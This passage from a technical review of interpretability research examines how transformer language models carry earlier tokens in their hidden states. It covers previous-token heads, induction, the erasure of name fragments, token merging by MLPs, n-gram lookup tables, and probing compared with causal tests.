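Catruna and Radoi also varied how many tokens around the mask matched the other copy. The benefit was 0.03 nats with no matching neighbors, 2.28 with one match on each side, and 4.29 with two. Further matches added almost nothing. This suggests that the models store and use two tokens on each side. A probe can't show that the models use those tokens, but this experiment doesn't show whether a linear probe could identify them. The researchers did train linear probes on the same vectors, but to predict the fraction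 of the whole sequence that was masked. The probes failed on the embeddings and explained 82% to 91% of the variance after one layer of attention.

The bidirectional models were no better than the causal models at using context from one side. When only the left neighbors were visible, the two-layer diffusion model gained 2.23 nats from the repetition, compared with 3.46 for the causal model. With both sides visible, it gained 4.39. A bidirectional model may therefore have a weaker record of the previous token than a causal model of the same size, because it also has to store the next token. Probing both models for the token at offset −1 would test this.

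Research on larger diffusion models has not focused on how they read neighbouring tokens. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two open diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with the causal models Llama and Qwen. The causal models directed much of their attention to the first token, while the diffusion models spread theirs over several positions, mostly punctuation and other structural tokens, which changed between layers and generation steps. The paper averages its measurements over all heads in a layer, so a single head that copies the next token would hardly show up.

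*Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes linear probes on LLaDA, but they predict the type of the masked word rather than its neighbours. They were more accurate with 10% of the text masked than with 90%, presumably because more of the neighbours were visible. Anyone probing for neighbours in a diffusion model should therefore keep the masking rate fixed and report separate results for masked and visible positions. If the neighbour is masked, the model can't read it, so the probe measures how well the model predicts it.

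Models converted from causal to bidirectional attention would allow the cleanest comparison between the two. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) describes a diffusion model that starts from a causal model's weights and has the same layers and width. Before further training, the two models differ only in their attention mask, and the training keeps the new model's hidden states close to the original's. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares such pairs, but it examines which components matter for a task rather than which tokens can be read.

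The same probes, for offsets −3 to +3, could run on both models in such a pair. At offset +1, the causal model's score would show how well a probe can do when the model has only predicted the next token. A much higher score in the converted model would be good evidence that it copies the token from the next position. The scores at −1 to −3 would show whether the converted model lost some information about earlier tokens in making room for later ones.

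## Finding the attention heads that bring earlier tokens in

If a probe can read *el* from the vector at *Tower*, attention must have moved it there, in one step or several. The simplest route is through a previous-token head. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and 69 of them give more attention on average to the previous token than to the token at any other offset.

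Researchers can find the heads that attend to the previous token in a causal model by running ordinary text through it, averaging each head's attention weights at each offset, and ranking the heads by their average weight at offset −1. In Kim's 12-layer transformer, the top head put 75% of its attention on the previous token.

### What a previous-token head writes

Take a head in layer 1 of Llama-2-7b, with *Tower* at position 5:

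1. The query at position 5 has a much higher dot product with the key at position 4 than with any other key, so nearly all of the attention weight goes to position 4.
2. The value matrix turns the embedding of *el* from 4,096 numbers into 128.
3. The output matrix turns these 128 numbers back into 4,096, and the attention block adds them to the residual stream at position 5.

Write $e(x)$ for the embedding of token *x*, and *W* for the product $W_O W_V$. If the head puts all its attention on position *t*−1, and one ignores the other heads, the MLP and the normalization steps, the result is

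$$h_t = e(x_t) + W e(x_{t-1})$$

A linear probe can tell the two tokens apart only because *W* changes the direction of the embedding. If *W* were the identity matrix, "el Tower" and "Tower el" would give the same vector, and no probe could recover the order.

*W* has rank at most 128 because everything passes through 128 numbers. That is enough to identify a token, since the random-direction estimate is that 128 dimensions can hold about six tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

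The formula also gives a probe that needs no training. It scores each candidate token *v* by the dot product of $W e(v)$ with the hidden state. This is the square map to the embeddings, with the transpose of *W* in place of the trained matrix. If a trained probe finds *el* and this one doesn't, either another head brought *el* in or a later block changed its form.

### How reach grows with depth

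A second previous-token head, in layer 2, reads a vector at position *t*−1 that already contains two tokens. If it has the same *W*, the vector at *t* becomes

$$h_t^{(2)} = h_t^{(1)} + W h_{t-1}^{(1)} = e(x_t) + 2W e(x_{t-1}) + W^2 e(x_{t-2})$$

At *Tower*, *iff* now appears as $W^2$ applied to its embedding, although no head at *Tower* attended to *iff*. Each further layer adds one more token. After *L* such layers,

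$$h_t^{(L)} = \sum_{k=0}^{L} \binom{L}{k} W^k e(x_{t-k})$$

In practice, heads in different layers have different matrices. If these are $W_1$ in layer 1 and $W_2$ in layer 2, the previous token's vector is multiplied by $W_1 + W_2$ and the vector of the token before it by $W_2 W_1$. Reach can also grow by more than one token per layer. If the layer-2 head attends to position *t*−2 instead, it brings in the tokens at both offsets −2 and −3.

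The most distant tokens also contribute the least to the vector. If *W* halves the length of every vector it copies, and the terms of the sum are treated as perpendicular, then after four layers the token at offset −3 accounts for about 3% of the vector's squared length and the one at −4 for about 0.05%. The estimated threshold for reading a token in Llama-2-7b is about 0.5%, so the token at −3 would be readable but the one at −4 would not.

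Two-step copying may be rare in small models. Elhage and colleagues call a chain of two copying heads a virtual attention head, because it acts like a single head whose matrix is the product of the two heads' matrices. They found that these chains lowered the loss of a two-layer model without MLPs only slightly, but note that they could matter more in larger models.

### Three constructions for n-gram models

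Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that a transformer can gather a fixed number of recent tokens exactly. An n-gram language model predicts the next token from only the last *n*−1 tokens, so a 4-gram model predicting the token after *Tower* uses *iff*, *el* and *Tower*. The proofs assume hard attention, in which a head gives all its weight to the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among the positions that tie for highest.

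| Construction | Layers | Heads per layer | How the vector stores the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head per token | 1 | *n*−1 | Each head outputs one token |
| One layer per token | *n*−1 | 1 | One slot per token, filled layer by layer |
| Single head | 1 | 1 | As decimal digits |

With one head per token, each head must find the position a fixed distance *k* back. Svete and Cotterell give it a query at *t* and a key at *j* that depend only on position:

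$$q_t = \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{t}},\ \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{t}}\right), \qquad k_j = \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{j+k}},\ \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{j+k}}\right)$$

Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product reaches its maximum of 1 only when they are equal, at *j* = *t* − *k*. The value matrix then copies the token at that position. But at position 500, the dot product for the correct key is only about one part in a billion larger than for its neighbor, so an ordinary softmax would spread its attention over many positions.

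The version with one layer per token works like the $W^2$ calculation but keeps the tokens in separate slots. Each vector has *n*−1 slots, and the first initially holds the position's own token. Each layer copies the most recently filled slot at position *t*−1 into the next empty slot at position *t*. The vector at *Tower* therefore gains *el* and then *iff*, and a linear probe could read both perfectly.

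The single head attends equally to all the tokens in the window and stores their exact order in the decimal digits of the vector's entries. For the history *abaa*, after rescaling, the entry for *a* is 0.1011 and the entry for *b* is 0.0100. A 1 in the second decimal place means that the token was second in the window. The MLP layers that follow can extract the digits, but a linear probe could reliably read only the oldest token, which determines the largest entry. With two symbols and a window of two, the newer token is *a* when the entry for *a* is 0.01 or 0.11, and *b* when it is 0 or 0.10, so no single cutoff separates the two cases.

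Svete and Cotterell do not suggest that trained models use any of these mechanisms. The slots for a 4-gram model with Llama-2-7b's vocabulary would need 96,000 dimensions, but Llama-2-7b's residual stream has 4,096. They do conclude that looking at individual heads can't reliably show whether a model has learned an n-gram model, because such different circuits give identical predictions.

### How a head finds the token next to it

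A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, but the token embeddings contain no information about position. Models with rotary encodings, such as Llama and Gemma, add this information during the attention step. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on the distance between their positions. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

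Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, explain how a head can use the fast pairs to attend to a token at a fixed distance. Suppose all keys are the same before rotation, and the query is that key turned back by one step. After rotation, the query lines up exactly with the key at *t*−1. For the fastest pair, with the score at *t*−1 set to 1, the scores at *t* and *t*−2 are both 0.54. The key seven tokens back scores 0.96, because the rotation repeats about every 6.3 tokens, but pairs that turn at other speeds can break such near-ties. The same method works for any other distance, such as *t*−2 or *t*−3.

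Google's Gemma 7B has a previous-token head of this kind in its first layer. Barbero and colleagues measured the average size of each pair in the model's queries and keys, and found that most heads rely on the slow pairs. Two first-layer heads stood out for using the fast pairs, and both attend by position. Checking which pairs a head uses is therefore a quick way to find candidates.

GPT-2 instead adds a learned position vector to each embedding. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out from the weights alone how its first layer favors nearby tokens. Write *p* for the position vectors, *A* for the combined query and key matrices and *b* for a bias. Apart from normalization, the score that position *t* gives to position *j* is

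$$(e_t + p_t)^\top A\,(e_j + p_j) + b^\top (e_j + p_j)$$

Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, $b^\top p_j$, rises steadily with *j* over most of the range. The causal mask removes all positions after *t*, so the highest remaining values are just before *t*. Another term, $p_t^\top A\,p_j$, is wavy and also tends to be high for positions close to *t*. Together, these two terms concentrate attention on the last few tokens.

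The term $e_t^\top A\,e_j$ depends only on the two tokens. In head 7 (counting from 0), the highest scores for *iens* are with *sap* and *Al*, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens", and the highest for *Jackson* are with *Peter*, *Jesse* and *Michael*. Kamoda and colleagues tested how well these scores pick out the tokens that often come before a given token in real text. Head 7 achieved 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while head 1, which mostly matches identical tokens, achieved 0.40.

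A head like this copies the previous token more strongly when it and the current token belong together. The first layer may therefore record *el* at *Tower* better than *the* at *river*. Head 7 also tends to give rare tokens more attention.

On real text, head 7's average attention from position 500 was close to what the position terms predict. But the analysis covers only the first layer, and part of it depends on bias terms that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 don't have.

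The cleanest previous-token head in GPT-2 small is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from 0). On average, the offset it attends to second most gets only 1% as much attention as the previous token, compared with 33% for the earlier heads L2H2 and L3H3.

L4H11 hardly depends on precise position vectors. Giving each group of ten neighboring positions the average of their vectors leaves its attention pattern almost unchanged. The more precise position information comes from the causal mask. Some early heads spread their attention roughly evenly over all earlier tokens, which produces a signal that changes from one position to the next. Preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11's pattern.

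L2H2 uses this signal indirectly. Its scores rise toward later positions, and the mask removes everything after *t*, so the current token would normally score highest. But the head also gives low scores to tokens that match the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. This fails when the same token occurs twice in a row. L4H11 appears to combine the output of several such heads into a sharper pattern. The record of the previous token may therefore build up over several layers, and a probe that does poorly at layer 1 may do much better a few layers later.

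### How much the early layers depend on nearby text

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how far back the early layers draw information from, without looking for particular heads. They ran a model on passages from the Pile and saved the hidden state at a token. Then they cut the text to the last 5 or 10 tokens, ran the model again and compared the two hidden states at each layer. They first subtracted the average hidden state, because all hidden states share a large common component, and then computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

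With five tokens left, the similarity fell gradually from layer 0 to layer 10, then roughly leveled off until a small rise at the last layer. Even with ten tokens left, it was usually not close to 1, so the early layers use some text from farther back.

A vector could also stay similar because the current token's embedding dominates it. To check this, the team kept only the current token and a start-of-text marker. Even right after layer 0, the similarity was much lower than with five tokens, so nearby tokens already make a large difference by then.

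The averages hide large differences between kinds of token. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context:

| Kind of token | Similarity to the full-text vector |
|---|---|
| Word fragments and less common words | Extremely high |
| Common words, such as *the* and *of* | Notably lower |
| Full stops, commas and newlines | Lowest |

The team's explanation for the first row is that a fragment like *iff* means little until the model has combined it with its neighbors, so the model can only process more distant text afterward. A comma or *the* doesn't need to be combined in this way. They also suggest that the model uses commas to summarize the preceding clause, which can be longer than ten tokens. Another possible cause is that models attend by default to some early full stops and newlines, which have unusually large vectors. Shortening the text can turn an ordinary full stop into one of these default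 targets.

Probes for offsets −1 to −3 are therefore most likely to succeed in early layers on fragments. The truncation test can't replace these probes, because a token from outside the window could be readable even when the similarity is very high. A cosine similarity of 0.99 leaves 2% of the vector's squared length unexplained, about four times the estimated threshold for reading a token in Llama-2-7b.

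Similarity can also be high when the nearby tokens aren't readable. The team guesses that similarity rises at the last layer because predicting the next token often requires only local text, and the model discards information it had stored for later positions. In Kim's transformer, the previous token was much harder to read at the top layer than two layers below. These findings are compatible, because the last tokens can determine a prediction without the vector recording which tokens they were.

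### Testing whether the model uses the previous token

The best-understood use for a record of the previous token is induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence, as with "Dursley". Suppose the phrase "Eiffel Tower" appears for the second time in a text and the model has just read *el*. Finding the earlier *el* doesn't help directly, because the vector there can't contain the token that followed. Searching for *el* doesn't find the earlier *Tower* from its embedding alone either, because the embedding doesn't record which token came before it.

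A previous-token head solves this by adding *W e*(*el*) to the vector at the earlier *Tower*. With *A* again standing for a head's combined query and key matrices, the score an induction head gives that position now includes

$$e(\textit{el})^\top A\,W e(\textit{el})$$

The head can learn an *A* that makes this large whenever the two tokens match. The head then attends to the earlier *Tower* and copies *Tower* as its prediction. In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, heads in different layers interacted substantially only by supplying keys in this way, and the mechanism worked even on repeated strings of random tokens.

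In models with position vectors in the residual stream, a head can instead find the earlier *el*, look up its position, and use that to find the next position. This doesn't work with rotary encodings, which Kim's transformer uses.

To test whether the transformer relies on its previous-token heads, Kim removed the output of the three strongest ones and measured the loss on induction tokens, which are tokens that complete a pair that appeared at least 64 positions earlier. For comparison, Kim also removed heads that attend little to the previous token.

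| Heads removed | Loss increase, induction tokens | Loss increase, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Three strongest previous-token heads | 0.300 nats | 0.096 nats |
| Control heads | 0.018 nats | 0.025 nats |

The loss on induction tokens rose by similar amounts in both training runs, 0.276 and 0.324 nats, while the loss on all other tokens rose by only about 0.05 nats. Although induction tokens make up just 19.3% of the text, they account for about 60% of the total increase in loss.

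A stricter comparison gave a slightly weaker result. Kim drew 100 random sets of three heads and measured how often removing each set made the model mispredict induction tokens it had previously predicted correctly. In one training run, 2 of the 100 sets did at least as much damage as the previous-token heads, so the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the other run, none did. Compared with control heads that had similar attention statistics, such as how far back they attend, the previous-token heads did significantly more damage in both runs.

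Removing a head can also harm a model just by putting it in an unfamiliar state. Activation patching avoids some of this by restoring a head's output instead. Kim gave the model a 256-token passage twice and changed the first copy so that the token to match came before a distractor instead of the right answer. Kim then restored the original output of the strongest previous-token head, only at the position of the right answer. This recovered 50% of the lost preference for the right answer in one training run and 26% in the other. Substituting the same head's output from an unrelated passage recovered nothing.

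A head's role can be hard to detect when other heads do the same job. When GPT-2 small is repeating "ninja turtle pirate" and has reached *ninja*, it normally gives *turtle* a probability of 99%. Altering L4H11's attention so that it marks *pirate* as the token that followed *ninja*, and doubling its output, lowers *turtle* to 26% and raises *pirate* to 65%. Without the doubling, the change has little effect, presumably because other previous-token heads still supply the right answer. A researcher who tested L4H11 only at normal strength might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

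These experiments show that the heads matter, but not that they provide what a probe reads. One can check this by removing the heads and testing the trained probe for offset −1 again. If its loss barely changes, the probe has been reading *el* from another source. A new probe trained after the removal would show whether *el* is still readable in another form.

### Readable information that a model does not use

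Two studies from 2026 show how misleading a successful probe can be. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to match the most recent one that is still open. Linear probes on the residual stream could read the nesting depth and a measure of the distance between brackets.

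Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions that the probes used. On the harder versions of the task, removing the depth directions didn't reduce accuracy, although the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth. Removing a few distance directions also had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy substantially. But when they blocked attention from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 96.7 percentage points. Blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

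When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the layer-1 head attends. A test that changes only the residual stream can miss this effect. The models are tiny, and their task depends on finding a single token, which favors attention over information spread across the vector.

The timing of probe results was also misleading in Darade and Thorat's digit-extraction models, whose outputs did not depend on a quotient that probes could read. Probes read the quotient best after layer 2. Blocking the output positions from reading the quotient's position in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Blocking layers 2 to 9 reduced it to 91%, and blocking layers 1 to 9 reduced it to 35%. The most important read therefore happened in layer 1, before the quotient was most readable. Probes could also read much of the quotient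 from untrained networks, so its presence was partly due to the architecture rather than training.

For earlier tokens, the same comparison requires a probe of limited rank. A full probe for Llama-2-7b has more rows than the vector has dimensions, so removing every direction it uses could erase the whole vector. A rank-128 probe for offset −1 uses only 128 directions. One can remove these at the layers where induction heads form their keys, remove 128 random directions in a separate run, and compare the loss on induction tokens. If the loss rises equally in both runs, the probe has probably found a copy of *el* that the induction heads don't depend on.

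## Telling whether a token was lost or re-encoded

Suppose a linear probe can read *el* from the vector at *Tower* after layer 2 but not after layer 10. The model may have lost the token, so that no practical decoder can recover it. It may have stored the token in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can read, like the decimal digits in Svete and Cotterell's single-head construction. Or it may have merged the fragments into one feature for the Eiffel Tower, in which case anyone who recognizes that feature and knows the name's spelling can infer that *el* came before *Tower*.

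Merging is easy to mistake for loss, because a probe can fail to read a token from a merged feature even when that feature is perfectly linear. If every name has its own direction, the probe's row for *el* has to include the direction of every name whose second-to-last token is *el*, but training can only add the directions of names that occur in the training text.

### Erasure at the ends of words and names

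Feucht and colleagues tested their probes on CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts, using only the 5,063 that Llama-2-7b completed correctly. Accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of each prompt's subject. It did not fall sharply at the other tokens, though there was a milder drop at the subject's first and middle tokens.

Erasure depends on how many tokens the subject has. It occurred with two-token and three-token subjects, but at one-token subjects the probes recovered the preceding token nearly 100% of the time, more often than at tokens outside the subject. This helps rule out the explanation that the facts a language model collects at a subject's last token crowd out the record of earlier tokens, since the model has to collect facts at one-token subjects too. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the token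 before a one-token subject is part of the prompt's template and often a common word, while the token before *Tower* is a fragment of a name.

The same pattern appeared at 80,606 word-final tokens from 500 Wikipedia articles. Feucht and colleagues split the text into words at spaces, which leaves punctuation attached, so *together* followed by a comma counts as a two-token word ending in the comma. This may be why word-final tokens make up almost a third of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the articles. The result for names doesn't have this problem, because a separate program identified the names.

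All these results come from two Llama models, and the CounterFact test covers only subjects the model knows. Feucht and colleagues leave open what happens with invented towns or people who aren't famous. If merging causes erasure, fragments of unfamiliar names should stay readable through more layers.

### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues also turned the effect into a score, to find out which sequences of tokens a model treats as units. The score compares two depths, the outputs of the second and tenth layers (layers 1 and 9 in their numbering). Write $\delta(t,i)$ for the drop between these depths in the probability that the probe at position *t* gives the correct token at offset *i*. For a sequence of *n* tokens from position *p* to position *q*, the score is

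$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ is the sum of the drops at offsets −1 and −2 for tokens inside the sequence, taken over all its positions, and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the same sum for tokens that come before it. The score is high when tokens inside the sequence fade and tokens before it do not.

Take the sequence *Star*, *Wars* in "They watched Star Wars", with invented probabilities:

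| Probed position | Token to recover | Second layer | Tenth layer | Drop | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Wars | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | + |
| Wars | Star | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | + |
| Wars | watched | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | − |
| Star | watched | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | − |
| Star | They | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | − |

The positive terms add up to 1.40 and the negative ones to 0.25. Dividing the difference by 5 gives a score of 0.23. If every token had faded by 0.10, the score would have been −0.02. The negative terms also lower the scores of pieces of longer names. In "Eiffel Tower", the sequence *el*, *Tower* scores lower because *iff* and *E* fade too, so the full name should score higher.

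The score also rises when a token before the sequence becomes easier to read between the two layers, because that token's drop is negative and the formula subtracts it. Without this increase, a two-token sequence can't score above 0.4. The highest-scoring two-token sequence in the Pile sample for Llama-2-7b, *storm*, averaged 0.72. By the published formula, more than two-fifths of that came from preceding tokens becoming more readable rather than from erasure.

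To build a vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues scored every sequence in a document and picked the highest-scoring ones that didn't overlap. They then averaged the scores of sequences that occurred more than once. For Llama-2-7b, the 500 Wikipedia articles yielded 1,808 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But this vocabulary included only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles, and recall on the Pile was 1.7%. For Llama-3-8b, recall was about 0.1%, and only 5% of the Wikipedia sequences were words or names. Many of the others were longer chunks, such as "by per capita income".

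Erasure may still be common despite such low recall. The published figures imply that the articles contained about 35,000 different multi-token words, and many of these probably occurred only once, which kept them off the list. It is more worrying that recall depends so much on the choice of the later layer: it was 1.6% with layer 9, but only 0.2% or 0.3% with layers 5, 13, 17 and 21. If fragments stay unreadable once the model has erased them, using a somewhat later layer should have produced much the same words. The accuracy curves are much better evidence of erasure than the vocabulary lists.

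### Whether the probes had seen enough names

Feucht and colleagues argue that a shortage of names in the probes' training data doesn't explain why the probes fail on names. They say names were about as rare in that data as other test sequences, and that other fragments of the same names don't show the sharp drop.

This is a good reply to the claim that the training data favored ordinary text over names. But it doesn't separate merging from loss, because the median test sequence never occurred in the training text, and a linear probe would miss a merged feature in that case. The probe can't learn the direction for "Eiffel Tower" from text that never mentions it. Billions of tokens of training text would include many more names, and a probe trained on them might recover *el* at *Tower* from the landmark's direction.

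The probes may also have fitted the wrong positions. Each probe applies the same weights at every position in the text, and most positions aren't at the end of a name. If the model encodes *el* in a different direction at the end of a name, a new probe trained only on word-final tokens would reveal it.

### How fragments merge into a word

An MLP can merge two tokens with a single neuron. As in the estimate of how many tokens fit in a vector, write $u_{i,v}$ for the direction that stores token *v* at offset *i*, and suppose these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. At *Tower*, the hidden state is $u_{0,\text{Tower}} + u_{-1,\text{el}}$. A simple neuron computes

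$$a = \max\left(0,\ u_{0,\text{Tower}}\cdot h + u_{-1,\text{el}}\cdot h - 1.5\right)$$

The neuron's activation *a* is 0.5 when both tokens are present and 0 when only one is. The neuron then adds *a* times an output vector to the residual stream. If *w* is the direction for the landmark and the output vector is $2(w - u_{0,\text{Tower}} - u_{-1,\text{el}})$, the new hidden state is exactly *w*. The probes for *el* and *Tower* then fail, even though the new hidden state identifies both tokens. In "Willis Tower", *a* is 0, so *Tower* remains readable.

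Researchers have known for several years that trained models contain neurons of roughly this kind. Kamoda and colleagues describe 2022 work by Elhage and others that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into *Libert* and *arian*. In 2023, Gurnee and others found neurons in Pythia models that fire on several unrelated combinations, including "Bloomington" and "apple developer", so it takes a group of them to identify a word. Also in 2023, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found n-gram neurons in Meta's OPT models. They reported that some neurons remove from the residual stream the token that triggered them, which would directly produce erasure.

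*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) shows where merging happens. Busigin and Pinter took 8,933 words that are single tokens for Llama-2-7b and split each in two. They measured how well the pieces merged by how similar the late hidden state at the second piece was to the state for the unsplit word. *Po* and *or* merged well into "poor", while *err* and *or* merged badly into "error". They then ran the model on *err*, *or*, but replaced the second layer's attention output at *or* with the one from *po*, *or*. This change alone moved the late hidden state 53% of the way toward "poor".

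Other pairs shared their first piece, such as *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*. Swapping the attention output between these had almost no effect, but swapping the second layer's MLP output again closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the current one. In an ordinary phrase like "the cat", where there is nothing to merge, swapping the attention output had only about an eighth of the effect.

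The model merges a word's tokens quickly. For two-token words, the third layer's output already contained enough information to close 80% of the gap, and for six-token words the seventh layer's output did. The erasure score starts from the second layer's output, so it misses anything the model erases before then. Attention and MLPs divided the work in the same way in all twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested, though models that add learned position vectors, as GPT-2 does, needed more layers. The study covers only words that the tokenizer would normally leave whole, which excludes names like "Eiffel Tower" that have no single-token version to compare with.

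*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) tested words that always take several tokens. It used a method from *Patchscopes* (2024), which inserts a hidden state into a new prompt so that the model can put the state's content into words. The prompt asked Llama-2-7b to repeat a word twice, with the vector from the word's last token in place of the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all of the word's tokens correctly in 64% of cases.

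The strongest evidence against loss is that the model could still spell the word from a single vector, taken from the layers where linear probes become less able to recover the fragments. It succeeded in at least one layer for 77.4% of words. The model may not merge the other 22.6%, or the prompt may not have worked for them.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether MLP updates cause the merging. They split words like "eating" into a stem and a suffix. At the suffix, they removed the MLP updates that most resembled the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates made little difference. The model also uses the merged word. When they did the same to country names that had been split and asked for the capital, accuracy fell from 88% to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed random updates.

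Kaplan and colleagues think of this as looking up the word in an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter disagree, because the merged word faded smoothly when they scaled down the MLP's output. That is weak evidence against a lookup, since scaling down a vector that the MLP had looked up would also weaken it smoothly.

Attention patterns may explain why the fragments don't come back. In two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first in the early layers, but this attention later falls by up to 90%. Later layers could copy *el* to *Tower* again, but they mostly don't attend to *el*.

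### Recovering words from single characters

Merging also works on input that models rarely see in training. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the hidden states with the input embeddings and counted a token from the normal tokenization as recovered if it ranked among the top five matches at any position. In the best layer, 51% to 97% of these tokens met this test, depending on the model and the question set.

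The score counts a token as recovered even if it shows up far from its own characters, but a stricter version that counted only matches at the right characters led to the same conclusions. High recovery doesn't guarantee good answers. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest recovery, 51% to 55%, but lost only 2 to 9 points of accuracy on character input, while Llama-3.2-3B had higher recovery and lost 31 to 36 points.

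Yang and colleagues then removed each recovered word's direction from the hidden states at its characters. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers, where words first appear, but hardly at all when it started in late layers. Blocking attention among the characters of a word in the first five layers also reduced recovery. The models therefore seem to build words in early layers, use them, and no longer depend on them at those positions in later layers. An earlier token that fades in the upper layers may likewise have been used already.

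### Models with built-in n-gram tables

Some recent models can look up common token sequences instead of merging them with attention and MLPs. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a DeepSeek module that stores vectors for short sequences of tokens. The paper gives an example of the merging that Engram is meant to avoid. In an ordinary model, the vector at *Wales* in "Diana, Princess of Wales" stands for the country in layers 1 and 2, for a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and for Diana herself only in layer 6.

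At *Tower*, Engram works in three steps:

1. It hashes the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers in several large tables.
2. It joins the rows into one memory vector $e_t$.
3. It multiplies this vector by a learned matrix and a gate between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The gate depends on how well the memory matches the current hidden state:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t)\cdot\text{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

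σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the examples Cheng and colleagues show, the gate opens at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

Engram's stored vectors seem to replace much of the early layers' computation. At the last tokens of names, layer 5 of a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram was most similar to about layer 12 of a comparable model without it. With Engram switched off, the model kept only 29% of its score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but 93% of its score on a reading comprehension test.

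A probe for earlier tokens may do badly on this kind of memory. The rows for "el Tower" and "el Niño" are separate, so nothing forces them to share a direction for *el*. The vector determines the previous token except when hashes collide, but a linear probe may have to learn each combination separately.

Engram is also an exception to the rule that only attention moves information between positions. The original version passes its output through a short convolution that combines the memory at *t* with the memories at *t*−3, *t*−6 and *t*−9. Each memory covers up to three tokens, so a single module can give one position information about the last 12 tokens.

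Companies now use such tables in large models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters that looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens and leaves out the convolution. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has hashed n-gram tables, according to *NGM* (2026), and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that Qwen kept the convolution. Researchers could switch off the table in these models and check whether a probe for offset −1 gets better or worse. They would need to interpret the result carefully, because the rest of the model was trained with the table on.

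### Stronger decoders

If a linear probe fails and a stronger decoder succeeds, the token was not lost. Any further conclusion depends on which vectors the decoder reads.

| Decoder | Vectors it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | One position, one layer | Spells 64% of multi-token words at layers 5 to 7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One position, one layer | Recovers about half the words of 16-token passages |
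| LLM-Microscope | One position, all layers | Best at determiners and punctuation, worst at nouns |
| Gradient-based inversion of GPT-2 | All positions, last layer | Recovers 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly |

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct all the text before a token from that token's hidden states. A learned pooling step combines the states from every layer into one vector, a small MLP transforms it, and a trainable copy of the language model generates the text. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the decoder's loss on Wikipedia text was lowest at determiners, such as *the*, and punctuation marks, and among the highest at nouns.

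This fits with Klafka and Ettinger's finding that the subject of a sentence was easiest to identify in GPT from a later *the*. It also fits with erasure being strongest at the end of a name, since nouns are more likely than commas to be there. But the decoder is a language model that can guess a lot of text on its own, so some of the difference could come from how predictable the text before each kind of token is. We could measure that with a decoder that has no access to the hidden states.

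Because the layers are pooled, the results don't show what any single layer contains. Suppose *el* is easy to read at *Tower* after layer 2 and gone by layer 10. The pooled vector still includes layer 2, so the decoder can rebuild *el* as well as if every layer had kept it. The low loss at commas could come from one early layer or from all of them. The pooling weights wouldn't show which, because the layers' vectors differ in size and share much of their content. Finding out what layer 10 contains requires training a decoder on that layer alone.

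*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered nearly all of its prompts from GPT-2's hidden states, but its method reads the state at every position. It finds *el* from the vector at *el*, so its success doesn't show whether *el* can be read at *Tower*.

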